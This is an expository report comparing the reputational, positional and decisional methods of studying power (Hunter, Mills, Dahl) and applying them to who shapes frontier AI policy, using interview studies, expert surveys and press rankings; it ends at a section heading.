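# Elite and pluralist methods of studying power, applied to frontier AI policy

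## The question of who governs and three ways to answer it

It is easy to look up who has formal authority over a public policy. Under the US Constitution, Congress passes laws and the president signs or vetoes them, and the resulting statute usually names the agency that will fill in the details. It is harder to find out who shapes the policy. The idea may have come from a company's lawyers, a donor may have paid for the campaign behind it, and the official who signed it may have had little choice. Formal rules don't show this influence, so researchers have to investigate it, and they disagree about how.

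American social scientists argued at length in the 1950s and 1960s over whether a small elite ran the country and its cities or whether many groups shared influence. Much of the argument was about method. Sociologists who asked insiders for names, or who listed the holders of top posts, tended to find an elite, while political scientists who followed particular decisions tended to find none. The same question arises about artificial intelligence. Governments have begun to write rules for the most capable AI models. The companies that build those models lobby over the rules and write some of their own, and investors, foundations and voters also have interests in the outcome.

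### From Atlanta to New Haven

In *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter studied Atlanta under the pseudonym "Regional City" and argued that a small, stable group of men, most of them business leaders, stood at the top of the city. The sociologist C. Wright Mills made a comparable argument about the whole United States in *The Power Elite* (1956), which described connected circles of people at the head of the big corporations, the military and the executive branch of government.

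Both books caused a stir, and Hunter's upset political scientists in particular. According to *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, by G. William Domhoff of the University of California at Santa Cruz, political scientists had a near monopoly on the study of how governments make policy, and most of them doubted that a few people could hold so much power in any city. Domhoff believes that an upper class dominates American politics and has published long criticisms of the pluralist side, so his account leans towards Hunter and Mills, but the dates and positions he gives are not in dispute.

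Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, led the reply. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he objected that belief in a hidden elite often takes a form that nobody could disprove. A ruling elite here means a minority whose preferences regularly prevail when others disagree. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to be one, the believer can say that covert leaders stand behind them. If evidence then rules out the covert leaders, the believer can suggest that another group stands behind those, and so on without end. Dahl wanted evidence from cases, and he wrote, in a passage that Domhoff quotes, that neither Mills nor Hunter "has seriously attempted to examine an array of specific cases".

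Dahl's own cases came from New Haven, Connecticut, where he taught, and he reported them in *Who Governs?* (1961). The book opens by asking who actually governs when nearly every adult can vote but money, knowledge, social position and access to officials are spread very unevenly. Dahl considered the existing answers: competing parties, interest groups, a social and economic elite behind the scenes, a gifted politician who bends everyone else to his purposes, or a rootless mass and the demagogues who flatter it. He wrote that someone with a superficial knowledge of New Haven could argue persuasively for any of them. After several years of research, he concluded that an elite had once ruled the city but no longer did, and that different leaders now prevailed in different fields, with none dominating overall. This view is called pluralism.

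### The three methods

The reputational method is Hunter's. The researcher asks informed people who the powerful are and looks for the names that keep coming up.

In the positional method, which Mills used, the researcher lists who holds the top posts in the most important organisations and works out how those people are connected, for instance through shared boards, schools or earlier jobs.

Dahl's is the decisional method. The researcher picks specific contested decisions and traces who started each proposal, who blocked it and who won.

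Domhoff reduces the three methods to short questions: who stands out, who sits, and who wins? The methods also differ in the work they require. Most research on national power has relied on positional studies, partly because they can use public records and begin with thousands of names. The reputational method relies on interviews, which are easier and cheaper to arrange in a single city, and it has mostly been used there. Decisional studies need a detailed history of every case, including its early stages, because the order of events can change the answer. In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, Dahl describes a company president whose top officials comply at once with every new policy he announces. He seems to run the firm until it emerges that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to him beforehand.

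### Having a resource and using it

In 1957 the fifty largest property owners in New Haven, fewer than one in 1,600 of its taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. Their property was a power resource, something a person can use to gain influence, such as money, office or expertise. The figure doesn't show whether they used it for that purpose or whether they succeeded. Dahl reported in *Who Governs?* that the city's leading business people had only limited direct influence on local government decisions, and he treated this as a paradox to explain.

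Dahl illustrated the difference in a 1957 article with a professor who wants a student, Jones, to read a certain book over the holidays. Jones has about a 1 percent chance of reading it on his own, and a polite request doesn't change that. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to about 99 percent. The professor had the right to fail Jones all along, but it had no effect on what Jones did until the professor made the threat. Dahl called the base of a person's power "inert, passive" until the person exploits it.

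He also put a number on it. Behind the article lies an intuitive definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

M is 0.01 − 0.01, or zero, for the polite request and 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, for the threat. The 0.98 applies only to this student, this means of persuasion and this kind of response. Dahl saw no satisfactory way to combine power over different people and matters into one score, which is a reason to be wary of any single ranking of the powerful.

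The difficulty lies in estimating p₂, because nobody can observe the same legislature voting on the same bill both with and without the lobbying. Dahl conceded that his formal definition presupposes observations that researchers often cannot make. They would have to use substitutes suited to each project, and he expected those substitutes to differ in important ways. The three methods can reasonably be seen as such substitutes. An insider's opinion, a seat on a board and a win in a recorded dispute are all signs of what M measures, but they need not agree.

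Mills thought people could hold power without visibly using it, and wrote that whether members of the elite make a given decision matters less than the fact that they hold positions from which they could make it, since their failure to decide often has greater consequences than their decisions do. Dahl, by contrast, looked for evidence of power in how other people respond, and counted a strong position as evidence only so far as it let a researcher predict that response. Mills's point still has some force, because a company that could release a dangerous product but holds it back has affected everyone, even though no one has resisted it and no dispute has taken place.

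### Holding the posts, acting as one, getting its way

Someone who says that a small elite runs a city is usually making three claims: that a small group holds the top posts, that the group acts as one, and that it gets its way when other people want something else. One of these can be true without the others. Cabinet ministers hold the highest posts in a government but may disagree with one another, and the members of a trade association may agree on every point and still lose the vote.

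The publisher's description of Hunter's book says that the leaders of Regional City "form a small, stable group at the top of the social structure" and that they are responsible for whatever is done, or not done, in the community. A researcher could establish that the group exists and is stable without learning whether it ever overcame any opposition. Responsibility for what is not done is harder still to establish, because the researcher would have to show that something else would have happened without the group.

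Mills was more careful here than his critics sometimes allowed. He wrote that nobody can infer the direction of policy merely from policymakers' social origins and careers, since people from wealthy families may speak for the poor and self-made people may serve inherited wealth. He based his separate argument that the elite was unified on its members' similar schooling, friendships, overlapping board seats, and shared standards for admitting and promoting newcomers, and above all on the coinciding interests of the institutions they led. He acknowledged factions and conflicts over policy but judged that what held the elite together was stronger. He also said that analysts had to examine the actual decisions of people in power, and Dahl criticized his work on this point.

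Dahl accepted more of the elitist picture than the word "pluralism" suggests. *Who Governs?* reports that in each field of New Haven politics he studied, only a small number of people had much direct influence, which he defined as success in initiating or vetoing proposals. Both sides could therefore agree that few people decide, but Dahl denied that wealthy notables coordinated the city's affairs in private. A handful of leaders in every field is compatible with that arrangement, but also with a mayor who holds a broad coalition together, separate sets of leaders who each keep to their own field, or rivals who fight out their differences in elections and the courts. Counting the leaders is not enough to distinguish these arrangements. One also has to know whether the leaders are the same people from field to field, whether they want the same things, and how they settle disagreements.

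Showing that no elite rules a city does not show that everyone has a say. According to the encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies*, pluralists could show that no small elite controlled a city such as New Haven, and their critics could show that poorer residents had little voice in how officials governed it. Both findings could be true of the same city, but the two camps spent years arguing without addressing each other's claims.

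Each method therefore supports some of these claims better than others. Lists of office-holders are good evidence of who holds the posts, but connections between the people listed are only weak evidence of whether they act together. Traced decisions are the best evidence of who gets their way, at least in the disputes the researcher chose to trace. If the same allies appear in several disputes, that is also evidence of unity. Interviews are harder to assess because they record what insiders believe about power, and a well-placed insider may know things that no public record contains or may only be repeating what everyone says.

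### Four candidates, and what counts as frontier AI policy

In this report, frontier AI policy means laws, official rules and formal commitments on the development and release of the most capable AI models. It includes a law requiring companies to report safety test results, or a company's published promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. It does not include a school's rule about using chatbots for homework or an executive's hopeful remark in an interview.

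Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are the obvious first candidates because they have money and know more about their own systems than any outsider. Funders are the investors, philanthropic foundations and campaign donors who pay for AI companies or for work on AI policy. The categories overlap. Google, for example, trains its own models and has also invested in Anthropic, a rival developer.

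Governments belong among the candidates even though they have formal authority by definition, because that authority doesn't show who shaped a decision. An official who signs a rule may be approving someone else's draft, or may have pushed the rule through against everyone's advice. Dahl complained in *Who Governs?* that most theories of his day left little room for the politician, whom they treated as a mere agent of voters, parties, interest groups or the rich. It is easy to make the same mistake about a regulator or a senator who works on AI.

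Broad publics are people with no professional stake in AI policy, acting as voters, poll respondents, commenters or residents. Any influence they have is likely to be what Dahl called indirect. He found that most citizens of New Haven had almost no direct part in decisions, though elected leaders constantly kept voters' real or imagined preferences in mind. But leaders also shape voters' preferences, and Dahl doubted that direct evidence could fully separate the two effects.

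New Haven had one mayor and one electorate, but *Community Power Studies* repeats a long-standing warning from European scholars that even a city is not a self-contained political order, because national governments set much of what it can do. AI policy has no single political order at all. The European Union, the Chinese government, the US federal government and American states such as California all make rules, and a developer that sells its models widely has to deal with several of these governments at once. A group can lose in Sacramento and then win in Washington, where Congress can override state law, so who won may depend on where a researcher looks and when the study ends.

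AI companies also make some of the policy themselves. A developer's staff and directors decide which tests a model must pass before release, and they may publish the decision as a commitment. The public does not vote on it and rarely learns who argued against it. The decisional method depends on a dispute with visible sides, but a researcher studying these decisions may have little to go on except the participants' names and what insiders are willing to tell.

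## Asking insiders who has power: Hunter's reputational method

Floyd Hunter came to the study of power through social work. During the Second World War he set up canteens for soldiers in various cities, where he had to deal with whoever ran each place. He then headed a neighbourhood club for poor boys in Atlanta. His employers dismissed him in 1948 because he let Henry Wallace, a former US vice president, give a speech against segregation in the agency's building. Hunter then studied sociology as a graduate student and returned to Atlanta to find out where the city's new policies came from. At the start of *Community Power Structure*, he writes that "policies on vital matters affecting community life seem to appear suddenly" and that most citizens never learn who was behind them. Domhoff's *Atlanta* tells this story and gives the study's numbers.

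### How Hunter found his names

Hunter had to compile his own list of powerful people because cities don't publish one. He got the names of business leaders from the Chamber of Commerce, government officials from the League of Women Voters, and civic leaders from the Community Council. Newspaper reporters and other civic figures gave him the names of "society" leaders. The full list had 175 names.

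Hunter took the lists to 14 judges, professionals who knew the city well, and asked them to pick the top ten leaders. He kept the 40 people with the most votes, tried to interview them all, and succeeded with 27. He asked those 27 to name the city's most important leaders and to say how well they knew the others on the list. He also asked which two issues mattered most to Atlanta at the time.

The 27 mostly agreed with the list. They could also name people who weren't on it, and Hunter added the five who received at least four nominations each. Domhoff thinks critics have often overlooked this step, which he considers somewhat important because it shows that the interviewees had their own opinions and weren't just ratifying a list. That seems fair, although the 14 judges had put all 27 on the list, and people asked to name leaders may think first of their friends.

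Hunter put most of the same questions to 34 leaders from Atlanta's Black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers who advised the city. He had limited time and money, and he offered his leaders as a representative sample of the people near the centre of power, not a complete list.

### What the interviews showed

Most of the people Hunter spoke to believed that only a few men held power in Atlanta, mainly the owners and senior managers of the largest companies, such as banks and department stores, and the lawyers who worked for them. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. They had definite views about which of them were gaining or losing power.

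The answers depended on the question. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the city's most important leader, but when Hunter asked who would be the best man to head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 chose the chairman of Georgia Power & Light. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs, including the presidential campaign of his friend Dwight Eisenhower, and left most local matters to his vice presidents and lawyers. Despite his greater reputation, the utility chairman was probably more likely to run the next project.

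Hunter described Atlanta's leaders as overlapping cliques, or "crowds", within the downtown business community. The banking crowd might lead on one issue and the utility crowd on another, and he doubted that power in a city of Atlanta's size formed a single pyramid. The publisher's description of his book, which refers to a "small, stable group at the top", makes the men he interviewed sound more unified than they were. Hunter was also closer to Dahl than the usual contrast between them suggests, since Dahl too found different leaders on different issues. They still disagreed about who the leaders were. Hunter's crowds all came from the same business community, whose members knew each other well, while Dahl denied that any such group coordinated New Haven's affairs.

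Hunter answers his opening puzzle by describing how policies came about. A new policy usually began as talk among friends at lunch or at a club. These men wanted their businesses to grow, and they read the papers, consulted their hired experts and tried ideas out on one another. If an idea seemed plausible, they checked it informally with people from other crowds and changed it if needed. It might then go to the "49 club" or the "101 club", private discussion groups that drew members from across the city's leadership. After that, a committee might work out which organisations to bring in and who should be "out front" once the proposal became public. Someone might plant a background story in the newspaper. Even then, the leaders often dropped the idea if they expected resistance from voluntary associations or the general public. If all went well, the Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation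 made a formal proposal, and the citizens of Atlanta heard about it for the first time.

If a researcher studying power by tracing decisions starts with the formal proposal, they will miss most of the process, including the ideas that were dropped before that stage. The public also had some influence in Hunter's Atlanta without acting, because the leaders guessed in advance what it would tolerate.

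The leaders cared most about growth. When Hunter asked for the two major issues before the community, 23 of 26 named the development plan of the Central Atlanta Improvement Association, a downtown business group. Nine named a business-backed plan for new highways, and every other issue got fewer than five mentions. Among the 14 planners and welfare workers, four named housing and slum improvement, four named the development plan, and three named better race relations. Black leaders thought the main issues were schools and housing. Hunter went back in 1970 and found much the same split. Business leaders talked about a rapid transit system, a new airport and a downtown sports and convention centre, while Black leaders talked about housing and jobs.

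Who leads matters because of these differences. If everyone in Atlanta had wanted the same things, it would have mattered little whether a few businessmen or a large assembly chose the city's projects.

Hunter and two colleagues later applied the method in Salem, Massachusetts, and he extended it to the whole country in *Top Leadership, U.S.A.* (1959). According to Domhoff, the national study identified the same corporate leaders, policy groups and social clubs as his own work. Both men started from the view that business leaders were at the centre of power, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had doubted that view.

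### What the critics said

The objections came mostly from political scientists, and many of them concern the 14 judges. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, reports that Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, asked Hunter how many top leaders there are, what separates them from other leaders, how we know that the judges used the same standard as one another and as Hunter, and how we know that the judges were right. Hunter's cut-off at 40 had no particular justification, and a cut-off at 20 or 80 would have given a smaller or larger "elite" from the same votes. Charles Bonjean, who thought the method could be saved, tried to avoid the problem by asking the people on the final list to choose and rank the most influential among themselves.

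Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman also complained that by asking who the power elite were and how they operated, Hunter took for granted that an elite existed. Raymond Wolfinger pointed out that asking about power in general assumes that a leader is equally powerful on every issue. A manual for finding a community's influential people, in the Grazian Archive, warns interviewers not to reveal their impressions, since doing so will affect later answers. It adds that even the top people often have only a partial picture of how power works in their own town.

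The most basic complaint is that the method measures opinions about power rather than power itself. A man may be famous because newspapers write about him, or because he once won a fight over a bridge, and informants may confuse his social standing with influence. The sociologist William Gamson, who studied 54 New England communities, replied that a reputation for influence is itself a fairly stable resource that helps its owner persuade people. If a city councillor believes that a certain banker can sink any proposal he dislikes, the councillor may never bring one forward, and the banker's reputation will have changed the outcome even if the belief was false. Gamson claimed only that the method measures reputation well, and left open how reputation is connected with influence. Wolfinger had wanted to abandon the method, but Gamson thought it could be salvaged.

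Gamson's defence is a good one, but it gives up some of what Hunter wanted. Someone may have a resource that can win arguments and never use it, as Dahl had said of money and office, and nobody can tell from the votes of 14 judges whether they have used it.

The remaining objection, also the core of Dahl's 1958 critique, is that Hunter traced no decisions. Jones and Kaufman argued that he never showed that Atlanta would have run differently without its elite. Wolfinger added that you can't tell from a list of leaders whether they are allies or enemies. Hunter had asked his interviewees how well they knew each other, which partly answers this, but people who know each other well can be rivals. William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson replied that the critics hadn't tested their case empirically either, and that the method seemed highly reliable.

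### Two later studies of Atlanta

A method is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer. M. Kent Jennings, a pluralist political scientist, repeated Hunter's method in Atlanta for *Community Influentials* (1964) and found most of the same people. His main study found 57 of the 59 names from his pilot study, and those names included 23 of the top 27 from Hunter's list of several years earlier. At least 60 percent of the people on Jennings's list were in business. The list included two Black leaders, one woman (the superintendent of public schools) and one labour leader.

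A stable list could still be a list of celebrities, so it matters whether the people on it influenced decisions. Jennings also studied decisions in several issue areas (fields of decisions that a researcher examines separately) and found that most people with a reputation for influence had been influential in at least one. Those whom informants rated highest seemed to have more influence than those rated lower. He concluded that the technique is "neither so infallible as its supporters claim" nor as misleading as its attackers insist.

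Domhoff calls the study a complete vindication of Hunter and accuses Jennings of hiding the fact. Rice says instead that Jennings found pluralism where Hunter had found elitism. Each reading has some support. Jennings's numbers show that the judges had named people who really did take part in decisions. But a pluralist would also expect to find people with influence in "one or more" issue areas, and this is little evidence of whether they acted together. Jennings also reported that the method missed many of the people he called economic dominants, mainly local manufacturers and the managers of branch plants owned by national corporations. Domhoff answers that these were the wrong people to look for, because power in a city belongs to those with an interest in its land. He suspects that most of Jennings's influential people had such an interest, but he couldn't check, because Jennings declined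 to send him their names.

Domhoff takes a side in this dispute. Hunter told him the real names behind the book's pseudonyms, and Domhoff treats the pluralists' silence about Atlanta as a professional scandal. The figures he takes from Jennings are specific enough to be useful, but "vindication" is his own term.

The political scientist Clarence Stone gave Hunter better support by tracing decisions, as the critics had asked. His 1976 book examined how Atlanta cleared and rebuilt neighbourhoods under its urban renewal programme between 1950 and 1970. Members of the Central Atlanta Improvement Association sat on the housing authority and on a citizens' committee for urban renewal, and the mayor was a former downtown businessman. Stone found that the association wanted to expand the central business district into poor Black neighbourhoods that were also growing. Later writers called this kind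 of alliance a growth coalition, meaning local landowners, businesses and officials who share an interest in more intensive use of land.

From 1954 to 1962 the downtown coalition achieved nearly all its major aims. Its one partial setback came when a white middle-income neighbourhood blocked sites for low-income housing that the coalition had promised to Black leaders in return for their support. The Black residents who needed the housing bore the loss. From then until 1969, the coalition obtained land for a stadium, a civic centre and a university expansion, and it quietly vetoed repeated neighbourhood requests for public housing.

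Between 1956 and 1966, expressways, urban renewal and downtown building pushed one in seven Atlantans out of their homes. These were also years of protest, and for a while the protests seemed to work. Early in 1966 a neighbourhood group saved half its area from clearance. After disorder in two Black neighbourhoods that September, the mayor announced a goal of 17,000 new homes for people on low and moderate incomes, 9,800 of them within two years. A researcher who stopped at the end of 1966 would have recorded a victory for the protesters. Then the protests died down, officials stalled, and the city got only a few thousand of the homes. City officials blamed neighbourhood opposition, but Stone thought the lack of business support mattered more.

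Stone's findings support Hunter's claim about who got their way in Atlanta, at least over land, the issue the business leaders cared about most. They are weaker evidence for his method. Success in one city doesn't show that another 14 judges would pick the right people elsewhere, and Stone's study covers urban renewal, not schools or policing.

### Asking insiders about AI

Frontier AI policy looks like a good subject for Hunter's method because fairly few people work on it and much of the bargaining happens in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave that privacy as a reason for using interviews in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the nearest early study of the kind. They asked how AI companies might bring about regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that serves private interests at the public's expense. Birhane, Angius and colleagues have since counted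 reported cases of capture in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They found experts through published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches, referrals and the staff of relevant institutions. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, people at US advocacy groups and think tanks, grantmakers at a foundation, and four groups or individuals from the European Union and the United Kingdom. The researchers promised anonymity and showed each interviewee a table of ways companies can influence policy. They asked for any that were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI.

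Agenda-setting, meaning attempts to steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees' examples included the argument that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and developers' own safety policies, which can become the starting point for official rules. Advocacy, which includes private meetings, dinners and panel events, came up in 13 interviews. Ten interviewees mentioned influence through universities and think tanks, and nine mentioned companies' control over information about their own systems. Only four described donations and gifts as important at the time.

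An executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the early stage, before anyone has drafted a law, may be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like and the most powerful companies may be more involved in it. The Atlanta leaders Hunter studied similarly shaped policy over lunch and in private clubs before it was formally proposed.

The study doesn't show who has the most power over AI policy, because the researchers asked how industry gains influence. Government officials, foundations and voters therefore weren't candidates, and the foundation grantmakers were asked about companies, not grantmakers. Developers figured prominently in the answers, along with companies that deploy AI and their trade associations, but they weren't compared with anyone outside industry. The counts show how readily experts think of a tactic, not how often it has changed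 a rule. If agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, that may be partly because it was in the table the experts were looking at. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

Wei and colleagues also departed from Hunter's approach in Atlanta by contacting nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. Hunter interviewed the leaders themselves, then compared their answers with those of the professionals and Black leaders who had to live with their decisions. The 17 AI interviews correspond roughly to his interviews with 14 planners and welfare workers, and the AI study has no counterpart to his interviews with business leaders. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, interviewees mentioned preventing harm in 15 interviews and none of the other 13 goals in more than seven.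 The study doesn't show whether executives at the leading developers would give the same list.

In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) surveyed twelve decision makers in government, business, universities and civil society in North America and Europe, using questionnaires tailored to their jobs. Among other things, they asked them to rate their own influence over how their institution is run, and to say whether they could go for a coffee with a superior who has the power to make major changes and whether outsiders could contact them.

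The answers show why Hunter asked people about others rather than themselves. A senator reported having little influence over the people he worked with. Most respondents felt able to bring about change in their own organisations, including some with relatively little power. Almost all said that outsiders could reach them, which the researchers doubted. One of these was a public servant in AI policy who had declined to answer most of the questions for "ethical, political, safety, and security reasons". People can understate or overstate their own power, perhaps without knowing it. The questionnaire also covers far more than frontier AI policy. One respondent is a rabbi whose congregation had to move its services online during the pandemic. With 12 respondents, Mackenzie and colleagues don't claim that the findings generalise.

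### What surveys and lists ask instead

The obvious next step would be to give a large group of AI policy insiders a list of names and count the votes, but nobody appears to have published such a study in 2025 or 2026. Existing surveys of insiders cover other topics. For example, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports respondents' views on what AI can do and how to weigh its risks.

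The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank with a large membership, came closer with a survey that collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that nearly 70 percent expected frontier AI labs to gain more political leverage from AI than any other nonstate actors.

This result is narrower than it sounds, because respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, had to choose one type of nonstate actor from a short list: frontier labs together with large technology firms, armed groups, civil society and expert networks, criminal networks, or "other". The list had no separate option for investors, foundations or voters, and it excluded governments, so someone who thought the White House mattered more than all the companies combined would still have chosen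 the labs. The question was also about who would gain the most by 2035. Brandt and Segal's shorter write-up, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, reports this as a belief that the labs will be the most powerful nonstate actors by then, but a group can gain the most without becoming the strongest. In a separate question, 75 percent expected nonstate actors to gain leverage relative to states.

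Polsby's worry about the choice of judges applies here too. CFR recruited by email among its own members and a network of partner institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. On the related question of whether the ability to build frontier AI would be concentrated in 2035, 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected that it would be, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over. A younger panel would have given CFR a different headline result on that question, and perhaps on leverage as well.

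Journalists, unlike academics, publish names. For its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, in 2023, TIME collected recommendations from dozens of sources, and its editors narrowed hundreds of nominations to 100. For the second list, TIME (2024) also asked the people on the first one, much as Hunter let his interviewees add names. But TIME published no vote counts, and its editors made the final choice.

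The lists also change too quickly to measure power. In 2024, 91 members were new, but influence over AI probably did not pass to 91 new people in twelve months. In Atlanta, by contrast, 23 of Hunter's top 27 were still there when Jennings looked several years later. A magazine that publishes a list every year needs new people, but seeking them is a poor aim for a study of power. *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) presents the fourth edition as featuring the "best new additions" to its community of AI leaders.

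The list's omissions show the same thing. *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the 2026 edition left out Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had been on every earlier one. Nvidia had just reported one of the largest quarterly results in American corporate history. Its only representative on the list was its head of sustainability, while the actor Ben Affleck and the celebrity Paris Hilton were both included. If the list measured reputation, Huang's standing would have collapsed during one of his company's best years.

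Still, the press lists do show whom editors consider influential. The leaders category in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* has 23 entries. Only one is a government official, Arvind Raman, who directs the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and is acting head of the government's centre for testing AI models. The other 22 are nearly all company founders and executives. But TIME's editors were choosing people for their influence in AI, not over AI policy. An executive who decides what a chip company will build may matter a great deal to the technology and have no part in writing any law.

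Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces an interactive map of influence in Washington. Its journalists chose the names themselves, so the map shows one well-informed newsroom's opinion. They mention large numbers of lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars. Observers evidently notice money more than they did in early 2024, when interviewees singled out donations in only four of Wei and colleagues' interviews.

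*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, from Mapping AI, is closer to Hunter's method. Volunteers are compiling a directory of people and organisations, including philanthropies, advocacy groups and the media. Anyone with knowledge of the field can submit a name, which someone reviews before publication. The directory is roughly equivalent to Hunter's list of 175 names. It shows who is in the field, but without judges and votes it can't show whether a senator has more power than a newsletter writer. An open form will also tend to attract entries from people who already know about the project.

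### Two panels, one list of names

If someone ran Hunter's procedure on AI policy, the result could depend heavily on who the judges were. The following example uses invented candidates and numbers. Ten judges work in Washington as congressional staff, lobbyists or think-tank researchers, and ten work for civil society groups in Europe. Both panels see the same ten candidates, and each judge votes for five. One candidate funds a super PAC, a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to people running for office.

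| Candidate (invented) | Votes in Washington | Votes in Europe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a US developer | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| White House technology adviser | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| US senator with an AI bill | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Investor behind a super PAC | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Policy chief of a second US developer | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Director of a US foundation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| European Commission official | 3 | 10 | 13 |
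| Member of the European Parliament | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Head of a European developer | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Director of a digital rights group | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The Washington panel's top five are the chief executive, the White House adviser, the senator, the investor and the policy chief. The European panel's are the Commission official, the chief executive, the member of the European Parliament, the head of the European developer and the policy chief. Only the chief executive and the policy chief appear in both. A researcher who asked only the first panel would report that American politicians and a political donor share power with the developers, while one who asked only the second would hardly mention either. The panels could differ this way without any judge being mistaken, because the judges know different governments. The word "influential" doesn't specify a government, so each judge had to decide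 which one counted.

When the votes are added together, four people come out clearly ahead, but the senator, the investor and the member of the European Parliament tie for fifth place on nine votes, so the researcher has to invent a rule to choose between them. The ranking also depends on the size of the panels. If the Washington panel had 20 judges with the same spread of opinion, its votes would double, and the Commission official would drop from joint second to joint fifth.

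Some of the disagreement would go away if the researcher asked about one government at a time, which would also answer Wolfinger's complaint about treating power as the same on every issue. Publishing each panel's votes separately, as Hunter did with the priorities of his business leaders, professionals and Black leaders, would help too. The choice of judges is a weaker explanation for the votes received by the two people from American developers, since both panels voted for them while disagreeing about almost everyone else. The two may have won those votes through real influence in Washington and Brussels, or through fame, since the judges on both sides of the Atlantic read many of the same newspapers.

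## Mapping who holds the top posts: Mills's power elite

A researcher who starts from a list of posts doesn't need a panel of judges to name the powerful. Anyone can look up who heads a company or a government department, and they will get the same answer in Washington as in Brussels. Mills worked this way in *The Power Elite*, asking where the heads of the big corporations, the military and the executive branch came from, how they had risen and what connected them.

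### Three sets of top posts

Mills thought these three hierarchies had come to make the decisions that mattered because all three had grown and become more centralised. *The Structure of Power in American Society*, a 1958 article that condenses the book's argument, describes an economy once made up of scattered small producers that now belonged largely to a few hundred corporations. In his account, the federal government, once weak beside the states, now reached into every part of society, and the military, once small and distrusted, had become the largest and most expensive part of that government.

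Mills thought power in the United States had been organised differently in earlier periods. In his account, the elite of the early nineteenth century was at most a loose coalition. After the Civil War the corporations dominated, and J. P. Morgan's banking interests alone held 341 directorships in 112 companies. In the 1930s politicians took the lead, while business, organised labour and farmers pressed against one another and none of them controlled the government for long. Most pluralists would accept that account of the 1930s, but Mills argued that the Second World War had ended this arrangement. Executives came to Washington to run the war economy and stayed on, a seemingly permanent military threat gave the generals a say in almost everything, and professional politicians lost influence to both. The elite he described therefore belonged to a particular period and could break up if conditions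 changed.

Mills avoided the phrase "ruling class" because it assumes that an economic class also rules politically. He thought that generals and top officials had some independence from the rich, that the three groups were often in tension, and that they came together mainly where their interests coincided or in a crisis. Domhoff and most later researchers in this tradition disagree and put the corporate rich at the centre.

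Members of Mills's elite also had similar backgrounds. Most came from the top third of the income and occupational scale. They were native-born, mostly urban and Protestant, usually college-educated and, apart from the politicians, overwhelmingly from the East. Mills thought these origins mattered less than the standards by which members admitted and promoted others. A company that deals with the government benefits from hiring someone who has worked there, and a politician who depends on companies benefits from appointing someone from business. Over time, the people who rise in each hierarchy are those who already know the other hierarchies.

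The core of Mills's elite included people who had held commanding posts in more than one hierarchy, such as a wartime general who joins a corporate board. It also included corporate lawyers and investment bankers, who acted as go-betweens. Before Charles Erwin Wilson, the head of General Motors, became secretary of defense in 1953, the Senate wanted him to sell his shares in the company. Mills considered the sale a ritual. Wilson's friends, training and outlook all came from the corporate world, and Mills didn't believe he could represent any other interest, however honest he was.

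### The weakened middle

Mills accepted that American politics was full of competing groups, but he placed them on a middle level, with Congress, the parties, the unions and the farm organisations. He argued that they fought mostly over their slices of the existing pie, while decisions about war, peace and economic slumps bypassed them. He wrote that in the spring of 1955 Congress gave up all debate on decisions about Formosa, now Taiwan, that bordered on war. He saw the middle level as closer to a stalemate than to a moving balance. He thought so many scholars and journalists described the whole country as a balance of interests because they were middle class themselves, stood closer to the middle level, and got most of their political news from it.

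If Mills was right, a researcher who traces disputes in Congress will always find pluralism and miss the major decisions. But Mills could also dismiss any counterexample as a middle-level dispute, a problem close to Dahl's complaint about theories that nobody could disprove. Mills did offer a criterion for major decisions, the scope of their consequences, but he didn't list the major decisions of his time and check who had made them.

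Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, defends the book in general but admits that Mills didn't study decisions and in effect assumed the elite was powerful from the size of the organisations its members ran. Mills did have indirect evidence. The corporate rich owned a disproportionate share of the country's wealth and held far more than their share of top jobs in the executive branch. Pluralists replied that wealth can be distributed unevenly by accident and that people in high posts may be figureheads. Domhoff finds it unlikely that anyone behind the scenes was making decisions for the business leaders who have served in one cabinet after another. That is a fair answer about figureheads, but it doesn't show that those leaders decided as their old companies would have wished. Mills's only support for that was his argument about men like Wilson.

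### How to compute an interlock

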